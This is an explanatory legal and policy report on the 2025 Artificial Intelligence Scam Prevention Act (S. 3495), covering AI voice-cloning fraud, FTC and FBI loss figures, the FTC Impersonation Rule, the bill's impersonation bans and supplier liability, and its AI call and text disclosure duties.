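# The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act (S. 3495), introduced by Senators Klobuchar and Capito in 2025

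## AI impersonation fraud and the origin of the bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025), or S. 3495, is a United States Senate bill against impersonation fraud, including fraud that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to fake a voice or face. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced it with Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, on 16 December 2025, and they announced it the next day. The bill would write a ban on impersonating governments and businesses into statute and add a ban on copying any person's image or voice to defraud. It would require callers and texters to disclose when they use AI to pose as a human. It would also create an advisory group on AI scams and require yearly reports to Congress about them.

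Two federal agencies would do most of the work under the bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and other communications. Both write rules under powers that Congress has given them. A valid rule binds the public much as a statute does, but the agency can later amend or repeal it, and a court can set it aside if the agency exceeded its powers. A statute stands until Congress changes it or a court finds it unconstitutional. An FTC regulation, the Impersonation Rule, has banned the impersonation of governments and businesses since April 2024. The bill would put that ban in a statute, which would make it harder to undo.

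The senators gave their reasons for the bill in press releases on 17 December, and FedScoop (2025) covered them the same week in *Senate duo seek agency collaboration in mitigating AI-powered fraud*. In the release from the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, *Klobuchar, Capito Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, Klobuchar argued that AI has made scams more sophisticated, making it easier to trick people, "especially seniors and children", out of money or personal information. In the release from the Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito, Capito stressed that the bill "explicitly prohibits AI fraud" and gives federal agencies more power to act against it. According to the findings at the start of the U.S. Senate bill, law enforcement and the public also "need updated laws" to hold perpetrators to account.

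Witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 19 November 2024 disagreed about whether existing law was sufficient to combat AI fraud. Klobuchar sat on the subcommittee, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025) is the printed record. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies digital forgeries, wrote that existing legislation should be sufficient against fraud, with or without AI. He blamed law enforcement's limited resources and the inaction of the largest social media platforms. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, agreed that resources were short, saying the FTC had too few staff, but he also saw gaps in its powers. He said it usually could not fine lawbreakers and often could not even make fraudsters return stolen money. A new statute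 can address gaps in the FTC's powers but does much less about its staff shortage.

### How a voice-cloning scam works

Voice cloning uses AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person, based on a sample of that person's voice. A scammer can take the sample from a video on social media. Klobuchar told the hearing that a few seconds of audio are enough, while Farid gave a figure of 30 seconds. The scammer uploads the clip and a script to a cloning service, which generates audio of the copied voice reading the script.

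The scammer then calls with a pretext that leaves the victim little time to check. Brookman's examples were a relative who has just had an accident and a colleague who needs money wired at once. Personal details from the internet help the scammer tailor the story to the family or firm. Whether the victim can recover the money depends largely on the payment method. Brookman told the senators that in the United States credit cards carry fairly good protections and peer-to-peer payment apps weaker ones, while money sent by cryptocurrency, gift card or wire transfer is hard to recover.

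Farid cited a study in which participants mistook a cloned voice for the real person's 80 percent of the time and correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only 60 percent of the time. Phone calls make detection harder because they degrade the sound, removing much of the information that detection software needs. When Klobuchar asked how the government could help verify audio over the phone, Farid said the burden should shift to the companies that sell the cloning tools. He recommended that families agree on a code word that any relative must give in an unexpected emergency call.

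Consumer Reports was already testing voice cloning companies when Brookman testified, and it published the results in March 2025 as *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required them only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account.

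The other two products were harder to misuse. Resemble AI required the user to record the voice live, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami judged somewhat effective because a scammer would first have to produce the statement with another cloning service. That is a small obstacle, since four of the other five products made clones easily.

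Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample and relied partly on information from the companies themselves, not all of which replied. The study also measured how easily a person could misuse these products in early 2025, not how often scammers misuse them.

Brookman guessed at the hearing that perhaps one in 30 uses of voice cloning is legitimate. He offered no data, and the legitimate uses can matter a great deal to the people concerned. Farid described how Representative Wexton of Virginia, who had lost the full use of her voice to a neurological disease, addressed the House using an AI copy of it. The bill bans copying a voice only when there is intent to defraud, so it would not prohibit a use like hers.

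### Cases before Congress and in the news

The closest thing to a case behind the bill is a story Klobuchar told at the hearing, 13 months before she introduced the bill. The husband of one of her employees received a call in what sounded like the voice of their son, a Marine, saying he needed help and money. Someone had taken the son's voice from the internet. The father grew suspicious because the son was not allowed to make calls from where he was stationed, and the call turned out to be fake. Klobuchar added that scammers were starting to target other military families in the same way. No specific fraud case appears in the bill's text or the sponsors' press releases.

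Other well-known cases provide context, though no sponsor cited them when presenting the bill. Farid described several to the subcommittee. In early 2023, a mother heard what seemed to be her distressed teenage daughter saying she had been kidnapped, and the scammer demanded $50,000. The mother called her husband and learned that the girl was safe at home. In 2019, an imposter used a synthetic voice to steal $243,000 from a firm based in the United Kingdom. In early 2024, a finance worker at the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid $25 million after a video conference in which fraudsters used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) to pose as the chief financial officer.

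In 2025, someone impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called the impersonation a threat to national security in the organization's *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, which announced a petition against voice-cloning companies with weak safeguards.

Neither family lost money, but their stories are weak evidence that such scams usually fail, because it is easier for a parent who saw through the trick to speak publicly than for one who paid. Brookman said that dozens of Consumer Reports members had described such calls, and that some had lost money even though they considered themselves savvy.

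### What the loss figures measure

The sponsors' figures and most others in this debate come from two federal complaint systems. The FTC collects consumers' reports in its Consumer Sentinel Network database. It published the 2024 figures in the *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) and has since released headline totals for 2025 (FTC, 2026). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose latest figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

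| Reported losses | Year | What they cover | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1.4 billion | 2024 | Scams by phone and text | Findings of the U.S. Senate bill |
| Nearly $2 billion | 2024 | Scams by phone, text and email | Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar |
| $2.95 billion | 2024 | Imposter scams, by any means of contact | FTC |
| $12.5 billion | 2024 | All fraud | FTC |
| $3.5 billion | 2025 | Imposter scams, by any means of contact | FTC |
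| About $16 billion | 2025 | All fraud | FTC |
| $893 million | 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | FBI |
| $20.9 billion | 2025 | All internet crime complaints | FBI |

The sponsors' two figures differ because the larger one includes email, through which people reported losing $502 million in 2024. Adding that to the bill's $1.4 billion gives $1.9 billion, which the senators rounded up. The $1.9 billion figure appears in an FTC post on Military Consumer, a website for service members. Both press releases put the loss per person in phone scams at $1,500 "on average", but the same post gives $1,500 as the median: half of the people who lost money this way lost more, and half lost less. The true average was probably higher, because a few very large losses can pull a mean far above the median.

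The FTC totals do not separate out fraud that involves AI. The FTC sorts reports by type of scam and means of contact, so a call that uses a clone of a grandson's voice is counted the same way as one from a stranger who pretends to be him without AI. The reports are unverified, and the loss totals for 2024 exclude any single loss of $1 million or more, so they would omit a fraud on the scale of the Hong Kong case.

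People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposters in 2025, including nearly $1 billion to business impersonators and about $920 million to government impersonators. The remaining $1.6 billion or so, which includes losses to scammers posing as romantic partners or relatives in distress, gives a rough idea of how much fraud lies beyond the existing rule. The bill's ban on copying individuals would reach only part of this remainder, because a romance scammer who invents a person and types messages has not copied anyone's voice or image.

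The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It found 22,364 complaints with AI-related information, about 2 percent of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of the total. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or other trusted contact to redirect a company's payments, accounted for $30 million, government impersonation for $7 million, and "distress" calls that mimic a loved one for just over $5 million.

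So the kind of fraud that Klobuchar described at the hearing accounts for very little of the money in the FBI's count. Some investment scammers use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives, which the bill's ban on copying people would cover. Others use AI to run thousands of chats at once without copying anyone. The FBI does not separate the two, so it is hard to say how much of the total the ban would affect.

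The $893 million figure is probably too low, though the FBI's argument for this is weak. The FBI notes that losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise AI was involved. But the gap would also exist if most of those scams used no AI. A better reason is that a victim fooled by a good voice clone can report only a call from a familiar voice. However, some victims may blame AI when the caller was human, which would inflate the count.

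The FBI's numbers support half of what Klobuchar said about who suffers. People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but bore $352 million, or 39 percent, of the losses. Those aged 17 or younger filed 355 complaints and reported losing about $126,000 in total.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to account for unreported scams. It estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that the group scaled up AI-enabled losses by the same factor as total losses. That method would account for victims who don't report a scam, but not for those who report one without noticing that it used AI.

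## The ban on impersonation and the FTC rule behind it

The FTC took a little over two years to write the Impersonation Rule. It first asked for comments in December 2021, published a draft in October 2022 and held a public hearing in May 2023. The final text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 1 March 2024 and took effect a month later. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote that it was the agency's first brand-new rule against an unfair or deceptive practice since 1980.

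Under the rule, nobody may "materially and falsely pose as" a government body, a business or an officer of either, or materially misrepresent an affiliation with them, including by inventing an endorsement or sponsorship. "Materially" means in a way likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services. Businesses include nonprofits, and officers include ordinary employees and agents. The FTC's examples of banned conduct include putting a government seal on a letterhead and registering a web address such as "rnicrosoft.com", in which the r and n together look like an m. The rule applies whatever the method, so a scammer who clones a bank employee's voice to sell a fake service breaks it.

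The FTC's draft rule made it unlawful to "falsely pose as" a government or business. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a nonprofit that opposed the rule, objected that this would forbid dressing up as a Microsoft executive for a Halloween party. In response, the FTC added the word "materially" and limited the rule to conduct in or affecting commerce, which excludes costumes, parody and political speech. It refused to add an intent requirement. To win civil penalties, however, the FTC must show that violators knew their conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied they knew.

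### The unfinished proposal on individuals

The rule covers only the impersonation of governments and businesses, so it does not apply to a caller who pretends to be someone's grandson. The FTC proposed to close this gap in the same issue of the Federal Register (2024) in which it published the rule. The proposal would have extended the rule's bans to the impersonation of any person or party, "whether real or fictitious", other than a government or business. In a footnote, the FTC confirmed that the proposal covered voice cloning.

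The word "fictitious" would have covered romance scammers who invent a suitor. From 2019 to 2023, people reported losing about $4.98 billion to romance scams, nearly 15 times the $339 million they reported losing to scammers posing as family or friends.

The FTC also wanted to make suppliers liable. Its 2022 draft would have banned providing the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation, regardless of what the provider knew. Trade associations warned that this could punish innocent companies whose services a scammer used. The FTC left the clause out of the final rule and proposed a narrower one, which would cover anyone who provides goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation.

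In a notice in the Federal Register (2024) of 26 December, while Khan was still chair, the FTC announced that it would not proceed with the clause on supplier liability "at this time". It set an informal hearing for 17 January 2025 on the impersonation of individuals alone. The FTC gave no specific reason, but the decision removed the need for cross-examination at the hearing, because all the factual disputes that commenters had raised concerned suppliers.

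The FTC has still not finalized a ban on impersonating individuals. Consumer Reports asked it in 2025 to resume work on one. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 lists the Impersonation Rule among current rulemakings but doesn't describe the planned change. The change probably concerns online platforms, because on 24 September the FTC (2026) asked whether it should update the rule to address their role in promoting impersonation scams.

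The FTC is considering new requirements for platforms whose advertising systems help such scams reach consumers, as McDermott reported in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's complaint that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", legitimate or not. Comments were due by 30 November, according to PRIA's *FTC Keeps Mail Scams in Check with Rule Renewal*, a summary on a website that tracks federal regulations.

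The title of the September notice mentions only governments and businesses, so the proposal on individuals looks dormant. The FTC issued the platform plan as an advance notice, which is an early stage of rulemaking. The original rule took 26 months to go from its advance notice to the final text.

### The bill's three clauses

The bill's drafters evidently knew the FTC's proposal. When the FTC announced the proposal in February 2024, it pledged to use "all of its tools to detect, deter, and halt impersonation fraud", and the bill's findings repeat that pledge almost word for word. But the bans in section 3(a) of the bill differ from both the rule and the proposal.

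Clause (A) bans deceptive acts in or affecting commerce that involve impersonating a government, a business or an official of either. Like the rule, it requires no intent, but it does not mention false claims of affiliation. In one case under the rule, the FTC alleges that a student-loan company called Superior Servicing pretended to be affiliated with the Department of Education. A court might treat that as impersonation, or it might decide that claiming to work with the government is different from claiming to be the government. The FTC could avoid the question by relying on the rule, which the bill leaves in place.

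Clause (B) makes it unlawful to "replicate any individual's image or voice" with "the intent to defraud". The clause lists AI as one way of doing this but does not require its use, so a stolen photograph on a fake dating profile might count. The clause also has no commerce requirement.

This clause is narrower than the FTC's proposal because it covers only impersonation that involves copying someone. It would not cover a caller who says "Grandma, it's me" in his own voice. The clause is broader in another respect, because the copying itself is the offence. A scammer would break the law by making the clone, even before phoning anyone.

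Clause (C) covers anyone who gives "substantial assistance" to a person violating (A) or (B), if the helper knows or should reasonably know what that person is doing.

| | Impersonation Rule | FTC's 2024 proposal | Section 3(a) of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Governments, businesses and their officers, including employees and agents | Adds individuals, real or fictitious | Governments, businesses and their officials; individuals whose image or voice someone copies |
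| Intent | None needed, but civil penalties require knowledge | Same as the rule | None needed under (A); intent to defraud under (B) |
| False claims of affiliation | Banned | Banned, including affiliation with individuals | Not mentioned |
| Supplier liability | None | For goods or services, with knowledge or reason to know that someone will use them to impersonate (dropped in December 2024) | For substantial assistance, if the supplier knows or should reasonably know that the person is breaking the ban |

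### Refunds and penalties after AMG Capital

Deceptive impersonation of individuals is already illegal under the FTC Act, as the FTC acknowledged when it made its 2024 proposal. Clause (B) would therefore affect what the agency can recover from scammers more than which conduct is illegal.

For about 40 years, the FTC obtained refunds for consumers by suing in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section does not authorise them. That left the agency relying largely on section 19, where the procedure depends on whether the defendant has broken an FTC rule.

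To get refunds without a rule, the FTC must first bring the case before its own administrative law judge, issue a final decision and defend any appeal. It must then file a new case in federal court and show that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. A rule lets the FTC go straight to federal court for refunds. It also lets the agency seek civil penalties for a first offence, which it otherwise could not do.

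The bill would treat a violation of section 3(a) as a violation of an FTC rule, which would give the agency this shorter route to civil penalties. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025, according to the FTC, and the agency normally adjusts the figure for inflation each January. The knowledge requirement for civil penalties would also apply. Section 3(a) provides only for FTC enforcement, so victims could not sue under it.

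By mid-2026, the FTC had brought a dozen actions under the impersonation rule and obtained over $70 million in redress. That is about 2 percent of the nearly $3.6 billion that people reported losing to government and business impersonators in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and many victims never report a loss, but the FTC has clearly recovered only a small part of the money.

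The FTC's two summaries of this work name eight of the cases and describe none as involving AI impersonation. The targets include businesses offering debt relief, health insurance and money-making schemes. Accelerated Debt Settlement, for example, allegedly posed as banks and government agencies to sell debt relief to older people. The cases show that the FTC can use the rule against companies with a product to sell, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work against an anonymous caller with a cloned voice.

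Larger penalties may not deter such callers much. In its 2024 proposal, the FTC cited research, mostly on criminal punishment, suggesting that the likelihood of getting caught affects behaviour more than the severity of the penalty. The agency still expected some deterrent effect.

### What a supplier should have known

Clause (C) revives the idea the FTC dropped in 2024, so the comments on the FTC's proposal are a useful guide to how companies might receive the clause. However, those comments predate the bill by more than a year.

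Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in generative AI companies, and the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, both supported a ban on impersonating individuals but contested supplier liability. Andreessen Horowitz objected in particular to a constructive knowledge standard, which holds a company responsible for what it should reasonably have known. According to the December notice in the Federal Register, the firm argued that this standard would cause direct and indirect harm. The trade group questioned whether companies would have to police the misuse of their products, and whether that would hold back useful technologies.

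The FTC had expected no compliance costs, reasoning that the FTC Act already prohibits supplying the means of fraud. But a company that has done nothing wrong may well spend money to avoid a lawsuit, and a rule that adds civil penalties gives it more reason to do so. Andreessen Horowitz was right to dispute the FTC's estimate, although nobody has reliably estimated the cost.

The FTC's clause also had a weak legal basis. The Telemarketing Act, the law behind the agency's rules for sales calls, lets it pursue those who "assist or facilitate" deceptive telemarketing, but the FTC Act has no such language. The agency relied on court decisions holding that anyone who gives another person the means to commit fraud is guilty too. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, replied that the supplier must have passed on a false or misleading statement, and that the FTC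 had identified no examples.

That objection is strong against applying the FTC's clause to voice cloning, because a company can sell a cloning tool without making any false statement. It is much weaker against the bill, because Congress can create a form of liability that the FTC Act lacks.

Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, supported the FTC's supplier clause. Khan argued that the companies behind these tools are often best placed to stop their misuse. She gave the example of a developer who designs software to make deepfakes of tax officials and should have known that scammers would use it. That case is easy because such software has almost no honest use, but a general voice-cloning service is a harder one. Any large provider has reason to suspect that some of its customers are scammers, and the FTC's wording might have made that suspicion enough for liability.

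The bill sets a stricter test. The supplier must have reason to know that the particular person it is helping is engaged in impersonation, and the help must be substantial. State attorneys general suggested a similar test to the FTC in 2022.

Even so, the bill's standard is stricter on suppliers than one the FTC already uses. In a settlement over money transfers, the agency barred Walmart from processing any payment it "knows, or consciously avoids knowing" results from fraud, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). A company that carelessly misses warning signs has not consciously avoided them, but it could still be liable under the bill.

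It is unclear how much checking the bill would require. Several of the cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested asked customers for only a name and an email address, which gives a company few warning signs to notice. Unless courts decide that a reasonable company would make basic checks, clause (C) could reward suppliers for knowing as little as possible about their customers.

### What a statute adds to a rule

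The existing ban would be harder to undo if it were a statute, and there has been some pressure to weaken it. PRIA's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams* describes a petition asking the FTC to apply the rule only to people who impersonate knowingly, with comments open until 28 February 2025. The FTC must already prove knowledge to win civil penalties, so the change would mainly have made refunds harder to obtain. Clause (A) does not require proof of knowledge, and the FTC could not add that requirement to a statute.

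That year, the White House's Office of Management and Budget also asked the public which regulations the government should rescind or replace. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists the impersonation rule among the rules and guides mentioned in 17 comments that the office passed on to the agency. Anyone could send a comment, so this is weak evidence that the rule is under threat.

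Litigation is a more serious threat to FTC rules in general. Courts struck down three other recent FTC rules, on subscriptions, car sales and non-compete agreements, and the agency removed them from its regulations in February 2026. But the FTC is unlikely to repeal the Impersonation Rule soon, because it has been publicising its cases under the rule and is considering extending it to platforms.

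A statute would add more through clauses (B) and (C), which have no equivalent in the rule. In its 2026 priorities, the FTC describes its job as enforcing the laws that Congress passes, and criticises "overactive rulemaking" under the previous administration. It may therefore be slow to finish the proposal on individuals by itself, but enforcing a ban enacted by Congress would fit those priorities.

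### Example: a cloned grandson

Suppose a man outside the United States uploads a clip of a student's voice to a commercial cloning service. He then phones the student's grandmother in Ohio and uses the cloned voice to pose as the student, claiming to be in jail, and she wires money for bail.

Clause (A) would not cover this call, because the scammer has posed only as her grandson. If he then posed as a police officer to demand the money, he would be impersonating a government official, and the existing rule could already apply to that part of the scam.

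Clause (B) would make the scammer liable for cloning the voice. The FTC could sue him in federal court for a refund and civil penalties, but it would have to identify him and find assets to seize. Several groups that commented on the FTC's rule supported supplier liability because, they said, foreign scammers are beyond the jurisdiction of American courts.

The FTC might be able to pursue the cloning company if it does business in the United States. Under clause (C), the agency would have to show that the company gave substantial assistance and should reasonably have known what this customer was doing. The case would be fairly strong if the company had ignored earlier complaints about his account, but much weaker if he was a new customer who had ticked a box saying he had permission to clone the voice.

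The company that transferred the money could face the same questions. The FTC has already pursued such intermediaries under existing law. Walmart paid $10 million to settle allegations that it let scammers use its money transfer service, and the payment processor Paddle paid $5 million over claims that it helped overseas tech-support schemes collect money from Americans. The phone company is a less likely target because the bill gives the FTC the same jurisdiction as the FTC Act, which excludes banks and common carriers such as traditional phone companies.

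## Disclosure rules for AI calls and texts, and the reporting duties

Section 4 of the bill would require disclosures in AI calls and texts by amending two existing laws. The Telemarketing and Consumer Fraud and Abuse Prevention Act (the Telemarketing Act) directs the FTC to regulate sales and fundraising calls, which it does through its Telemarketing Sales Rule. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which the FCC implements, restricts automated calls more generally. The new duties would apply even to callers with no intent to defraud, so in practice they would fall mainly on lawful businesses.

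### Sales calls under the Telemarketing Act

The U.S. Code defines telemarketing as a campaign that uses "one or more telephones" to sell something or solicit donations and involves more than one interstate call. The bill would count text messages and video conference calls toward the interstate call requirement, so a campaign conducted entirely by text would clearly qualify. But it would keep the telephone requirement, and a company that makes video calls from laptops could argue that it is not using a telephone.

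Current law directs the FTC to require telemarketers to disclose promptly and clearly that they are selling something or seeking a donation. The bill would have the FTC add a similar disclosure duty for anyone who makes or transmits a call or text that uses AI "to emulate a human being". This duty would not cover video calls, even though the bill counts them as telemarketing. An AI-generated salesperson could appear on screen without that disclosure.

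Callers would not have to comply until the FTC amended its rule, and the bill sets no deadline for the amendment. The FTC could then seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general could also sue. Under the U.S. Code, individuals can sue over telemarketing violations only if each has suffered more than $50,000 in actual damages.

The duty does not clearly cover family-emergency scams. A scammer posing as a jailed grandson isn't selling anything, so the FTC would have to argue that he was soliciting a "gift of money", a phrase that also appears in the definition of telemarketing.

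### What the TCPA already requires of AI callers

The TCPA, codified in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, prohibits calling a cellphone with an autodialer or an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has consented or there is an emergency. A similar ban, with more exceptions, covers artificial-voice calls to home lines. Recipients can sue for $500 per violation, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly.

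Congress did not define "artificial" when it passed the TCPA in 1991. In February 2024, the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that the term covers AI technologies that generate human voices. A caller who has consent can still use an AI voice, as Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out. The FCC announced, though, that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, and some news reports described the ruling as a ban.

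Consent for sales calls must be in writing. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), this is true even if a live agent controls the artificial voice.

Courts now have more freedom to reject the FCC's ruling. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA when they decide lawsuits under it. Mondaq's *Are Text Messages Telephone Calls for TCPA DNC Private Right of Action* explains that companies can now contest interpretations they largely could not challenge before. A defendant could argue that an AI voice is not "artificial", but this would probably fail because a computer-generated voice fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

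### Voices that copy no one

The bill would add AI voices to the statute by defining "artificial or prerecorded voice" to include computer-generated speech that "appears to authentically depict" the speech of "an individual who did not actually engage in" it. A clone of a grandson's voice plainly fits this definition. But an AI voice that a business uses may fall outside it if the voice doesn't imitate a real person, because the software hasn't faked any individual's speech.

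Calls using AI voices that do not copy a real person would probably still need consent, because the definition "includes" clones without excluding other voices. The FCC's ruling also covers "real or artificially created human voices", as JD Supra quotes it. However, a defendant could argue that Congress considered AI voices and chose to mention only those that copy people. After *McLaughlin*, a court could agree. The FTC's 2024 proposal on impersonating individuals avoided this problem by also covering fictitious people.

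### Autodialers and text messages

An ordinary text contains no voice, so the TCPA requires consent for it only if the sender used an autodialer. The statute defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them.

In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court read this definition narrowly, holding that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Noah Duguid had sued over texts warning him of logins to a Facebook account, although he did not have one. Facebook's system did not qualify because it sent alerts to numbers linked to particular accounts. The same reasoning protects many companies that text people from a list. The bill would add texts to the definition but keep the generator test, so it would not reverse *Duguid*.

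Courts also disagree about whether a text is a "call." The TCPA lets people sue over repeated "telephone calls" that break the do-not-call rules. In July 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that this right to sue does not cover texts. The plaintiffs said they kept getting texts advertising home sleep tests after they had replied "STOP" or joined the National Do Not Call Registry.

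The Seventh Circuit reasoned that in 1991 a telephone call meant communication by sound, according to Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026). Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* adds that nobody sent a text message until 1992.

The Ninth Circuit held in January 2026, in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, that texts are calls under the TCPA. Squire Patton Boggs' *Unconsented texts to DNC numbers* (2026) counted at least 10 district court decisions over the previous year that excluded texts from do-not-call suits, and at least twice as many that included them. The dispute continued in the autumn, when Zillow argued that its texts were not "phone calls", according to Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts*.

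The bill would settle the question for autodialers by adding "or send any text message" to that ban. It would leave "telephone call" unchanged in the do-not-call provision, which could strengthen the Seventh Circuit's position, because a court could infer from the difference that Congress chose not to cover texts there.

A small change to the TCPA's junk fax rule could matter more. The TCPA bans most unsolicited advertisements sent to fax machines, and the bill would extend this ban to advertisements sent "to a mobile device as a text message". The ban would apply even if the sender did not use an autodialer, and recipients could sue for $500. A company that texts advertisements to a list of numbers would therefore generally need permission, despite *Duguid*. The fax ban has an exception for existing customers, but one of its conditions concerns how the sender obtained the fax number, and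 it is unclear how that condition would apply to texts.

Two other changes would widen the TCPA. The bill would delete the word "residential" from the ban on artificial-voice calls to home lines, so the ban would cover business lines too. Its definition of a text drops an existing exclusion for most messages between users of the same internet messaging service, so the TCPA could cover apps such as WhatsApp.

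### Disclosure at the start of a call or text

The bill would add subsection (k) to the TCPA, requiring a disclosure at the beginning of any call or text that uses an autodialer or uses AI to emulate a human. Artificial-voice messages must already begin with the caller's identity, but the TCPA does not require them to mention AI. The FCC proposed its own disclosure rule in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (September 2024). The QUIET Act, a House bill, would create a similar duty for robocalls.

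The duty would apply even if the recipient had consented to the call. The FCC can exempt some calls from the TCPA's consent requirements, but that power would not extend to subsection (k). Club for Growth, a conservative political group, has asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on cellphones without consent, subject to call limits and opt-outs. The request was still pending in October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). If the FCC granted the request, the bill would still require those callers to disclose their use of AI.

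Subsection (k) also has no exception for personal calls. Someone who has lost her voice might have to begin with a disclosure when she phones a friend using an AI copy of it. The bill does not define "emulate", so it is unclear whether a text that AI drafted and a human approved would count. Because the duty applies to anyone who "makes or transmits" a call, a literal reading would include phone companies, which cannot add a disclosure to their customers' conversations.

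Individuals could not sue under subsection (k), because the TCPA allows private lawsuits only for violations of subsections (b) and (c), and the bill does not change that. States can sue over a pattern of calls that violates any part of the TCPA. The FCC could impose fines, but it would usually have to issue a warning first. In 2019, Congress removed that step for violations of the consent rules, but the bill does not remove it for subsection (k).

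| | Telemarketing Act disclosure | TCPA disclosure, subsection (k) | TCPA consent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | AI that emulates a human in telemarketing calls or texts | An autodialer, or AI that emulates a human, in any call or text | An autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice |
| Start date | When the FTC amends its rule | When the bill becomes law | Already in force |
| Federal enforcer | FTC | FCC, usually after a warning | FCC |
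| State lawsuits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual lawsuits | Only for damages above $50,000 | No | Yes, for $500 to $1,500 per violation |

Under existing rules, people can sue over AI calls they did not consent to. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action against three law firms that allegedly used AI-generated calls to find clients. People could not sue under subsection (k), which would matter mainly to those who agreed to a call but did not know they would be speaking to a machine.

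### Whether disclosure would help against fraud

A scammer who clones a grandson's voice will not disclose that at the start of the call. The best argument for the disclosure duty is that it would give enforcers a simpler violation to prove than fraud, which requires showing that the caller deceived someone and sometimes that he meant to. Under subsection (k), they would need to show only that AI was used to pose as a human and that the call did not begin with a disclosure, so they could act before anyone lost money.

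Even this could be difficult to prove without the caller's records, since AI voices are hard to detect over the phone. Enforcers would also have to find the caller, so the duty would be most useful against companies they can identify. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes two companies that agreed to pay a combined $145 million to settle allegations that they misled people looking for health insurance and overwhelmed them with robocalls.

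Disclosure could also make scammers' cloned voices more convincing. If people get used to hearing lawful AI callers identify themselves as AI, they may assume that a caller who doesn't is human.

### Example: an AI caller for a heating company

Suppose a heating company in Chicago uses an AI voice called Claire, which does not copy any real person, to phone past customers in Illinois and Indiana and offer them a discount on boiler servicing. Under the FCC's ruling, the company already needs each customer's written consent to make these calls to cellphones, even if an employee supervises them. Claire must name the company at the start of the call and promptly disclose that it is selling something, but it does not have to mention that it is an AI.

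Under the bill, she could meet both new duties by opening the call with "I'm an AI assistant calling from Lakeside Heating about a discount on boiler servicing." This would take a few seconds, but some customers might hang up.

If the company had consent but left out the disclosure in 2,000 calls, the customers could not sue under subsection (k), but the attorneys general of the two states could seek $500 per call, or $1 million in total. If the company had no consent, the customers could sue over the lack of consent, as they can now.

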